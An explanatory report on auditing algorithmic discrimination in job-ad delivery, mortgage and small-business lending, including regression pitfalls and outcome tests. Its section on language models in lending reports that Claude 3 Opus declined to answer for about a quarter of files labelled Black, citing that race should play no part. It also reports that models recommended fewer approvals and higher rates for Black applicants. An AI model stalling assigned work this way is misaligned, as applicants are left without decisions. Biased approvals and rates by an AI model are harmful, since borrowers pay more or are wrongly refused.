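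The pymetrics study is relevant to whether the applicants belong in one case. Lin reasoned in 2025 that the question of how the software affected people over 40 had one answer for the whole group. Workday argues that employers configure the features differently and that a court would have to examine each job. Pymetrics used many different models, and its results varied by position. Some positions showed adverse impact, but most of those that researchers could test did not. If Workday's tools vary as much, a pooled analysis could miss real discrimination, while a job-by-job analysis would make it harder to treat millions of applicants as one group. Candidate Skills Match may vary less, since it seems to apply the same matching method everywhere.

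### iTutorGroup and Amazon

Two older cases appear in almost every account of biased hiring software, but neither produced the kind of evidence an auditor would want. The first concerns iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC sued it in 2022, alleging that its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified applicants. One rejected applicant reportedly reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview.

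The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing, so no court weighed the evidence. The applicant's experiment was a matched-pair test with a single pair, like Collier's at St George's. It is more persuasive than one pair would usually be, because the alleged rule was a fixed age limit that would treat every applicant of the same age and sex alike. But applying such a limit by computer is ordinary disparate treatment, so the case is not evidence about systems that learn from data, although people often describe it as the first American settlement over AI in hiring.

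The second is Amazon's CV-screening tool, which Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described in October 2018. Amazon began building it in 2014 and trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men. By 2015 the company noticed that the tool rated men and women unequally for technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers removed the effect of those terms but couldn't be sure that other terms would not put women at a disadvantage, and Amazon later disbanded the team.

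Dastin relied on five unnamed people who knew about the project. The report gave no selection rates or error rates, so the size of the bias is unknown. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. The story is good evidence that a model trained on past hiring can learn to penalize signs of being a woman, but it doesn't show that any woman was denied a job at Amazon because of the tool.

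## Hiring: testing who is shown a job advertisement

Records of applications leave out everyone who never saw the job advertisement. If a platform shows a job mostly to men, most of the applicants will probably be men, and even a fair screening tool can't correct that.

### How a platform chooses the audience

An employer who advertises on Facebook sets a budget, a goal such as clicks or applications, and a target audience, for example all adults in North Carolina. The budget usually covers only a small part of that audience, so Facebook decides which people see the ad. Each time it has space for an ad on someone's screen, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

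total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Facebook generally sets the bid for each person on the advertiser's behalf and doesn't disclose it.

Suppose, ignoring the quality score, that an employer bids $1 per click. Facebook predicts a 2% chance that a man will click and a 1% chance that a woman will, so the ad is worth 2 cents in his auction and 1 cent in hers. If a shoe shop's ad is worth 1.5 cents in both auctions, the employer reaches only the man. Now suppose Facebook predicts a 2% chance for both people, but the shoe shop's ad is worth 1.5 cents in the man's auction and 3 cents in the woman's. The employer again reaches only the man. An auditor who knows only who saw the ad can't tell whether Facebook's prediction or the shoe shop's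 spending kept the ad from the woman.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) lists these and other possible causes of a skewed audience. Researchers have to rule out the first four in the table before they can attribute the skew to the platform's predictions.

| Possible cause | Example | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's targeting | The employer chose an audience that is mostly men | Target men and women equally |
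| Who is online | More men use the platform while the ad runs | Run two ads at the same time for the same audience and compare them |
| Competition | Other advertisers pay more to reach women | Do the same, with equal budgets |
| Qualifications | More men hold the licence the job requires | Compare two jobs with the same requirements |
| The platform's predictions | The software expects men to click more often | |

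### The price of reaching women

In an early experiment, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) found a large gender skew but couldn't identify its cause. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, they simulated 1,000 job seekers, half with Google profiles set to male and half to female. They visited 100 employment websites with each profile, then recorded the ads Google placed on the Times of India's site. Ads for a coaching service promising jobs at "$200k+" appeared 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women.

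The researchers found that ad by training a classifier on the ads that 900 of the simulated users received. The classifier then identified the sex of the other 100 with 93% accuracy. When the researchers repeated the experiment two months later, Google still showed the coaching ads only to men, but just 48 times, and chance could explain the classifier's accuracy. Datta and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the coaching company or Google's software had targeted men.

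Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths, so they could rule out the advertiser's targeting as the cause of any gap between men and women. They ran the website's ad on Facebook in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to all adults. Facebook showed it 28% more often to men than to women, about 2.53 million times compared with 1.98 million. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, at 45%.

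Price explained the gap between the numbers of men and women reached better than predicted clicks or women's position in each country did. Facebook suggested that advertisers bid about 5 cents more per click for women, when the average suggestion was 45 cents. The website had offered the same maximum for everyone, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women. Data from an online retailer suggested that women cost more because they were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket after clicking on an ad. Women who saw the job ad were also more likely than men to click on it, so an accurate prediction of clicks would have favoured women. The gap was not significantly related to the World Bank's measures of women's education, employment and equality in each country.

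Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence suggestive because they could not observe the auctions. Their evidence on who was online is mixed. They report that women were 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide but held only 44% of its profiles, which matches women's share of the ad's showings. Neither the user figure nor the profile figure is a precise baseline, since the website stopped the campaign in each country after roughly 5,000 people had seen the ad.

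The ad also reached more men than women on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, it was shown 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women. The researchers tried to correct the imbalance on Facebook by running a separate campaign for each sex, but Facebook rejected the ads because its anti-discrimination rules don't let employers exclude either sex from a job ad, even to balance the audience.

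### Identical budgets and audiences

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found further support for the price explanation. They ran one ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people the ad reached with the smallest budgets and under 45% with the largest.

The researchers then tested whether anything besides price affected who saw an ad. They advertised eleven types of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so every ad had the same competitors and the same people online to see it. Any difference in who saw the ads had to come from their content. To keep a single photograph from determining the result, they ran each ad with five pictures, four of which showed a Black or White man or woman.

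The ads for lumber jobs reached audiences that were up to 90% male and up to 72% White. The ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached audiences that were up to 85% female, and those for taxi jobs reached audiences that were up to 75% Black.

The figures for race are less certain than those for sex. Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers but not their race, so Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of White voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, and inferred race from where the viewers lived. If people near Charlotte were more interested in taxi work than people near Raleigh, the regional difference would look like a racial gap. The researchers removed this problem in their tests of housing ads by also running each ad with the regions swapped, but they did not do this for the job ads.

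In another experiment, the researchers took photographs that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the target was every adult in the United States, men made up about 60% of the people who received the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% of those who received the invisible "female" ones. Since viewers couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software had evidently analysed the image files and predicted who would be interested.

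### Jobs with the same requirements

A platform could argue that these results arose because more men than women are qualified to fell trees. Imana and colleagues tested that argument in 2021 by advertising pairs of real vacancies that had similar requirements but came from employers or industries with different proportions of women.

| Job | Vacancy where men are more common | Vacancy where women are more common |
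|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women are 17.9% of sales staff at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women are 62% of sales staff at jewellers) |

The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time, with neutral text and pictures, and repeated each comparison with three audiences. If the software selected viewers only by their qualifications, both ads should have reached the same proportion of women. On Facebook, the ad listed in the right-hand column reached a significantly larger proportion of women in all nine comparisons.

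On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant gap. The ninth showed a barely significant gap, in the opposite direction from the one in the workforce. With nine tests at the 5% level, an even-handed platform would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time.

LinkedIn may still have a smaller skew that the tests missed. It doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from each viewer's county, which LinkedIn withheld for 31–44% of the showings they examined. In one of the driver tests, women made up 54% of the identifiable audience for Instacart and 49% for Domino's. With samples of that size, the gap needed to be about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant.

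In the tests above, the researchers asked Facebook for as many applications as possible, as most employers probably would. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three comparisons for each job. Asking for applications therefore seems to increase the skew but not to be its only cause.

Two jobs with the same requirements may not interest men and women equally. If women are more likely to click on Instacart's ad than on Domino's, Facebook's predictions may be accurate. But a woman who would happily deliver pizza then misses the vacancy because of what other women tend to click on. Imana and colleagues argue that US employment law allows a preference based on qualifications but may not allow one based on predicted interest. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the law applies to advertising platforms.

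### Meta's settlement and the system it built

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over its delivery of housing ads and settled the case the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts the audiences of housing ads (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The settlement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). It covers only housing, but Meta (2023) announced that it would also use the system for job and credit ads.

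The system compares each ad's actual audience with the people it could have reached. For every group, it takes the share of all recent ad showings in the target audience that went to that group, and the group's share of the showings of this particular ad. Then

variance = ½ × the sum of the differences between the two shares, ignoring their signs.

If women receive 50% of all ads shown to the target audience but only 40% of the showings of one ad, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. The software then raises or lowers the bids to bring the shares closer together. Of the housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, 91.7% must have a variance by sex of 10% or less, and 81% must meet the same limit for estimated race.

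Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system independently. Meta rejects housing and job ads that lack the proper label, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as golf, insurance and a hair product, and ran each with and without the housing label. Without the label, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The system therefore does what the settlement requires, but on average the labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached.

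The result for the employment label was much worse. The researchers ran the hair-product ad, which they expected Facebook to show mainly to Black women, with three audiences:

| Label on the ad | Black share of the people it was shown to |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Meta's voluntary extension to job ads seems to have corrected only a small part of the skew. The evidence comes from a single ad that wasn't for a job, so results for real job ads might be better or worse, and Meta may have changed the system since.

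The settlement's targets also have gaps. They count showings instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no variance by sex. The targets give small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta has done this.

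As another remedy, they split the budget into separate campaigns for each group, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, used a similar method on Google Search for a state agency whose ads for a business-support website had gone disproportionately to men. Their version also included people whose sex Google couldn't infer, whom a split between men and women would have left out. It reduced the skew and limited the extra cost of targeting by sex. An employer can't do this with a job ad on Facebook because of the rule that stopped Lambrecht and Tucker, but Meta could do it on the employer's behalf.

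### Findings against Meta in the Netherlands and France

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. According to MediaLaws, the women's rights group Clara Wichmann Foundation brought the case with the campaign group Global Witness. Dotto reports in CNN's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Facebook had mainly shown women ads for "typically female professions". The institute held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this.

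The institute accepted that Global Witness's research into the algorithm established a presumption of indirect discrimination, as the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains. The complainants did not need Meta's code or internal data to establish it. Once there is such a presumption, European equality law requires the company to disprove the discrimination or justify it.

France's Défenseur des Droits, a public rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Acting on a complaint from Global Witness and two French women's groups, it recommended that Meta change the system and report back within three months, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the company rejected the decision. Neither the Dutch opinion nor the French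 recommendation has the force of a court order.

### From seeing the ad to getting the job

None of these experiments counted applications or hires, so they don't show how much skewed delivery changes who gets a job. The effect could be much smaller than the skew. Facebook showed Lambrecht and Tucker's ad 28% more often to men than to women, but men's clicks outnumbered women's by only 2% (3,570 to 3,507).

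Equal numbers of clicks from men and women don't prove that the skew was harmless. If Facebook had shown that ad equally often to both sexes, and each sex's click rate had stayed the same, women would have made about 56% of the clicks. The effect might be small for lumber jobs if few of the women who missed the ad would have applied. People also hear about vacancies from job boards, recruiters and friends, which could make up for an ad they never saw or add another skew.

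A platform could measure the effect by delivering the same vacancy in its usual way to one randomly chosen group of users and in balanced proportions to another. The employer would then record who applied from each group and whom it hired. Outside auditors can't do this alone, because they control neither the delivery nor the employer's records.

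## Lending: comparing applicants who carry the same risk

Lenders record most of what they judge applicants on, such as income, debts and past repayments. An auditor can use these records to compare applicants who look equally risky, and check whether the lender turns down one group more often or charges it more.

### How the adjustment works

The usual tool is a regression, a formula that predicts each decision from several facts at once. For loan denials, auditors often use a logistic regression:

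log odds of denial = a + b₁ × debt + b₂ × income + … + c × group.

The odds are the chance of denial divided by the chance of approval. Statistical software finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and c that best fit the lender's past decisions. If "group" is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White ones, c measures the remaining difference between Black and White applicants with the same debt, income and so on. Raising e to the power c gives an odds ratio, and a ratio of 1 means no gap remains.

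People often misread odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. If a White applicant has an 8% chance of denial, the odds are 8 to 92, and multiplying them by 1.8 gives a 13.5% chance, about 1.7 times as high. If the White applicant's chance is 50%, the same odds ratio gives 64%, or 1.3 times as high. Some auditors avoid this by using a linear regression, in which c is a gap in percentage points, and they use the same method for interest rates.

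The result depends on which facts the auditor includes in the comparison. In this example, 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants have the same incomes and debts, and the lender decides by credit score alone.

| Credit score | Share denied | White applicants (denied) | Black applicants (denied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 800 (40) | 500 (25) |
| Low | 25% | 200 (50) | 500 (125) |
| All | | 1,000 (90, or 9%) | 1,000 (150, or 15%) |

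An auditor who adjusts for income and debt but has no credit scores will still find a gap of 6 percentage points between groups. The gap disappears when the auditor also adjusts for credit scores. If people with low scores do default more often, the first result was a false positive for bias.

Suppose the two rows are districts of a city instead of credit scores, and people in both districts repay equally well. The lender denies 25% of applicants from one district and 5% from the other for no good reason, and more Black applicants live in the first. Adjusting for district makes the gap disappear again, but this time it hides a real bias. The numbers are identical in both cases, so the regression can't show which factors belong in it, and the auditor has to know whether a factor predicts repayment.

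Many factors predict default partly because they stand in for something else. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, give the example of an applicant's high school, which is correlated with family wealth and so with the risk of default. But two equally wealthy people of different races may have gone to different schools, and a lender that scores schools would penalize one of them for no reason related to risk. Bartlett and colleagues would allow such a factor only if its link with race disappears once the lender accounts for wealth and the other true causes of default. They suggest that regulators require lenders to prove this, because outsiders rarely have data on wealth.

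A similar factor led to a settlement in Massachusetts in July 2025, when the state's Attorney General, Andrea Campbell, announced that the student lender Earnest would pay $2.5 million. Campbell alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. A college's default rate may well help predict whether a former student repays, but using it also means judging applicants by their classmates. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the factor was justified. Such cases can still be brought under state law after the CFPB's 2026 rule change.

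### The dispute over mortgage denials

The Markup's 2021 investigation, whose method is described in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), shows how much a finding can depend on a missing factor. The Markup selected about 2.4 million mortgage applications from the public records for 2019. All were for conventional mortgages, which the government doesn't insure, and came from people buying a home to live in. The Markup ran a logistic regression with 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount, the ratio of debt payments to income, and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. Lenders had blamed earlier findings on the absence of those two ratios, which the government had only recently begun to publish.

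The odds ratios for denial, compared with White applicants, were 1.8 for Black applicants, 1.7 for Native American, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander and 1.4 for Latino applicants. The Markup reported them as 40% to 80% higher likelihoods of denial, which overstates the difference somewhat. It used the same wording for debt, reporting that applicants who spend at least half their income on debt were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with low debts. If lenders denied 5% of applicants with low debts, they would have to deny 230% of those with high debts, which is impossible. Treating 46 as an odds ratio gives a denial rate of about 71% for applicants with high debts.

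The industry's main objection was that The Markup's analysis lacked credit scores and credit history. In its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association said these "form the backbone of lending decisions". It also objected to the exclusion of government-backed loans, which are meant for people with lower scores and small down payments. Fairway Independent Mortgage, one of the lenders with the widest gaps, said its own analysis, which adjusted for credit, found no significant disparity.

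The Markup replied that it couldn't get the withheld scores, and that the industry groups had seen the analysis before publication and had found no error in the calculations. It also pointed out that the CFPB, which does have the scores, had found higher denial rates for people of colour among applicants with the same score. According to CBS News, The Markup also said that the Federal Reserve and the CFPB study government-backed loans separately too.

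The reply about government-backed loans is convincing, but the one about credit scores is incomplete. The CFPB's finding suggests that some gap would remain after controlling for credit scores, but it doesn't show how much of The Markup's gap would. Credit scores could matter a great deal, since the median score for standard conventional mortgages was 35 points higher among White applicants than among Black applicants.

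The Markup's estimate could also be too low, because its 17 variables include the White share of the neighbourhood's population. If lenders treat mostly Black neighbourhoods worse, adjusting for that share hides part of the effect, as adjusting for district did in the example.

Three Federal Reserve economists, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), later repeated the exercise in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* They used the confidential version of the records, which includes credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. This software, from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), assesses most applications and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. The lender's underwriters make the final decision and don't have to follow its recommendations.

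The 2024 working paper by Bhutta and colleagues covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. Among applicants with the same software recommendation, the gap fell to 4.3 points. Also controlling for credit score, the debt and loan ratios, income, lender and county reduced it to 2 points. With the same controls, the gap was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 1 point for Hispanic applicants. A study of Boston lenders in 1990 had found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants together.

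| | The Markup | Bhutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2.4 million, 2019 | Nearly 9 million, 2018–2019 |
| Type of loan | Conventional, to buy a home | Conventional and government-backed, to buy or refinance |
| Credit scores | No | Yes |
| Software's recommendation | No | Yes |
| Remaining Black–White gap | Odds ratio of 1.8 (about 5.5 points if White applicants' risk of denial is 8%) | 2 points (an odds ratio of about 1.3 at the same risk) |

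The conversions in the last row are rough because the two studies cover different loans, but they suggest that The Markup's figure would have been much smaller if it had included the missing data. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, similarly found gaps of 2 to 3 points for Black and Hispanic applicants after adjustment.

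### What the last two points mean

Bhutta and colleagues think even 2 points overstates how often lenders treat equally risky applicants differently because of race. Their two main arguments are both based on risks that lenders can see and the researchers can't, such as an applicant's cash reserves.

One test uses the underwriting software's recommendations to check for differences in risk that the researchers couldn't observe. The software doesn't know an applicant's race, so any racial gap in its recommendations must come from other facts in the file. Among applicants who looked identical in the researchers' data, the software was still 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants, who must therefore have appeared riskier in ways the data didn't show. The gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so unobserved risk doesn't explain why lenders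 denied them more often.

The second compares the 100 largest lenders. Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each lender was by how often it denied White applicants with similar finances. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the least strict had almost none. The researchers conclude that strict lenders hold everyone to tougher standards on facts missing from the data, and that minority applicants fall short of those standards more often. Loans from stricter lenders also went unpaid less often, which suggests that the standards reduced risk.

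Bias could also produce this pattern. If every lender denied Black applicants 1.5 times as often as identical White applicants, a lenient lender might deny 2% of White and 3% of Black applicants, and a strict one 10% and 15%. The gap would be 1 percentage point at the lenient lender and 5 at the strict one, even though hidden risk plays no part. The correlation would follow from the researchers' explanation, but it doesn't rule out bias.

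They also found signs of unequal treatment outside the lending decision. Lenders often attributed the extra denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify, and survey data showed that minority borrowers received poorer service. A loan officer who helps some applicants less with their paperwork could cause such denials without judging anyone's risk unfairly.

The public records are useful for finding lenders and cities with large gaps, and anyone can check the results, while the confidential records show how much of a gap recorded risk can explain. Neither study tested whether the underwriting software is fair. The Markup titled its story *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* without having seen the software's decisions. Bhutta and colleagues did see the software's recommendations, and found a gap of about 9 points between Black and White applicants.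 But they used those recommendations as a measure of risk, so their method would count the effect of any unjustified rule in the software as a difference in risk. Testing whether the rules are justified requires data on who repaid.

### The Apple Card inquiry

A regulator can demand applicant records that journalists don't have. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services obtained records from Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

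The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. The department explained that spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one is only an authorized user of the other's cards. It also criticized the customer service of Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, and the lack of explanation for the bank's decisions.

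The complaints compared husbands with wives, who weren't matched pairs because their credit files differed. The inquiry is therefore better evidence of whether the bank treated similar applicants alike. However, it doesn't show that credit records are a fair measure for a spouse whose name was never on the account.

### What borrowers pay

Studies of interest rates face the same problem of missing risk factors, but Bartlett and colleagues found a way around it. A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac passes on the risk of default and pays a fee set by a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The lender therefore pays the same fee for credit risk on any two borrowers in the same cell of the grid. If one of them is charged a higher interest rate, the reason must be something other than credit risk, such as the lender charging more to people who are less likely to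 shop around.

In the 2019 draft, Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates 7.9 basis points higher than others in the same cell on loans to buy a home, and 3.6 higher on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a 7.9-point difference adds about $158 a year to the interest on a $200,000 loan. The draft put the total cost at $765 million a year and reported that the gaps were about 40% smaller at online lenders, which use algorithms instead of face-to-face meetings.

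The published version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), is less favourable to the algorithms. It estimates the cost at over $450 million a year and finds that online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only for some FHA-insured loans. People who cite the 40% figure are relying on a result that is no longer in the abstract.

An interest rate is also only part of the price of a loan. A borrower can pay "discount points", an upfront sum that lowers the rate. If two people each borrow $200,000, one might pay nothing upfront and get a rate of 4.25%, while the other pays $2,000 and gets 4%. Comparing only the rates would make the lender look biased against the first person, even if it offered both the same choice. Bhutta and Hizmo used data on rates, points and fees in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2020). They found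 gaps in interest rates by race and ethnicity, but differences in points offset those gaps, and total fees didn't differ.

Later estimates vary. In the confidential records for 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of 1 basis point in rates and $40 in upfront fees on a $200,000 loan for Black borrowers, and 2 basis points and $80 for Hispanic borrowers. The FDIC study in National Mortgage Professional found a larger difference, with Black borrowers paying $1,583 more in interest and points combined than similar White borrowers on a conventional home-purchase loan of the same size. An auditor of loan prices should collect all the parts of the price and ask why one group more often chooses, or receives, the option with the higher rate.

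### Whether automation narrows the gap

If some of these gaps come from loan officers, replacing their judgment with software might reduce them. The clearest evidence comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, in which credit risk played no part. Under this programme, the US government guaranteed more than $800 billion of loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications on fixed terms and received so many that they had to choose whom to serve first.

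Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated the race of business owners from their names and locations. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans made by highly automated online lenders, 6.2% of those made by the four largest banks and 3.3% of those made by small banks. These lenders had different customers, so the researchers also followed small banks that automated their processing partway through the programme. The share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks that didn't automate. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the loan and the type and location of the business, the rise was 4.3 points.

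The strongest test used about 280,000 applications to Lendio, a website that passed each one to a lender almost at random. At online lenders, Black-owned businesses were as likely as others to get a loan. At conventional lenders, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely, and those sent to a conventional lender were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no loan from anyone. Applicants couldn't choose the lender, so differences in where people apply can't explain the result.

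Part of the benefit came from lower costs, which made small loans worthwhile, and from reaching areas with few bank branches. Howell and colleagues attribute another part to less discrimination, because automation had a larger effect in places with more signs of racial hostility, such as racist internet searches. One of the authors worked for Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. The banks had automated tasks such as checking payrolls rather than predictions of who would default, so the study provides little evidence about risk scores.

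The evidence from mortgages is less clear. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the US Mortgage Market*, found gaps in access to loans between minority and otherwise identical White borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. Where lenders used automated underwriting, gaps in access were smaller but gaps in cost were slightly larger. Bhutta and colleagues, by contrast, found that the unexplained gap in denials was, if anything, larger at online lenders.

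Researchers also disagree about how much a loan officer's race matters. Hurtado and Sakong found that it mattered little. In *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* (2022), Frame, Huang and colleagues found that disparities shrank considerably when minority borrowers worked with minority officers, and that those borrowers also defaulted less. If officers' knowledge of their customers helps them find good borrowers whom others overlook, automating their work could remove that benefit along with the bias.

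### Giving loan files to a language model

Unlike the software in these studies, which had a narrow task and couldn't use race, a general-purpose language model may respond to anything in the file. Bowen, Stein and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), using 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or White and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

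The model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for White ones with identical files, and it suggested interest rates 35 basis points higher. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect on approval. The gaps were wider for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the rate gap was 47 basis points, which would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years on an average loan. The model also approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and suggested rates 17 basis points higher for them, but it showed no significant difference between men and women.

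All eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested suggested higher rates for Black applicants. Approvals varied more between models. Llama 3 8B approved everyone, so it had no gap, while Claude 3 Opus approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than White applicants. Claude 3 Opus also gave a usable answer for only 74% of the files labelled Black, but for nearly all of those labelled White. It often declined on the ground that race should play no part in lending. Auditors should count these refusals separately, because a lender relying on the model might leave those applicants waiting.

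Few lenders would put an applicant's race in the prompt, so the researchers replaced the label with typically Black or White names. The approval gap with GPT-4 Turbo fell to 1.3 points and the rate gap to 10 basis points. When they used cities with large or small Black populations instead, the rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap wasn't significant. As with names on CVs, these names and cities may suggest wealth as well as race.

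When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" in each decision, the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. A lender that tested only approvals would have missed the remaining rate gap. Telling the model to obey fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

The eight models date from 2023 and early 2024. In hiring, most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black applicants, so an auditor can't assume that current models have lending gaps of this size, or even in this direction. The same instruction could also affect current models differently. A lender needs only public loan records and access to the model to rerun the experiment, so it can do so whenever it changes its prompt or model.

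## Lending: comparing risk estimates with repayment

Auditors can use repayment records to check for bias without knowing everything the lender considered. If a lender holds one group to a tougher standard, only the safest members of that group will get loans, and they should default less often than other borrowers. This check is called an outcome test because it compares what happened after the lending decisions. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) traces the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who introduced it in 1957.

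### Why default rates mislead

Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and accepts everyone whose chance of default is below 10%. In group A, half the borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk. In group B, they all have an 8% risk. The default rate will be 5% in group A and 8% in group B. An auditor who compared those rates would conclude that the lender had held group A to a stricter standard, even though it applied the same cutoff to everyone.

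The comparison can also miss bias. If half of B's applicants had a 5% risk and half an 8% risk, and the lender refused anyone in B above 6%, B's borrowers would default at 5%, the same rate as A's. The auditor would see no difference, even though the lender had turned away people in B who were no riskier than those it accepted in A.

Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. A group's default rate is an average over all its borrowers, including many far below the risk cutoff, but only the default rate of borrowers close to the cutoff shows how strict the lender was.

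*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) addresses this problem by estimating each group's cutoff and spread of risks together. Simoiu and colleagues applied the method to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, where the same problem arises with searches, and found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results. Gaebler and Goel suggest a simpler safeguard, which is to compare approval rates too. If a lender approves one group less often and that group's borrowers also default less often, the lender probably held that group to a stricter standard. If the two comparisons disagree, the auditor should draw no conclusion. This rule depends on an assumption about how risk is distributed in each group, but it would have prevented the mistake in the first example, where the lender approved everyone in both groups.

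### Finding the borrowers at the cutoff

Auditors can sometimes observe the borrowers near the approval cutoff directly, if something makes a lender stricter or more lenient for reasons unrelated to the applicants. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) used differences between loan examiners at a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom, which assigned applicants to examiners almost at random. If a strict examiner approves 50 of 100 applicants and a lenient one approves 60 of 100 similar applicants, the difference in profit between their loans comes from the ten extra borrowers, who are the ones near the cutoff.

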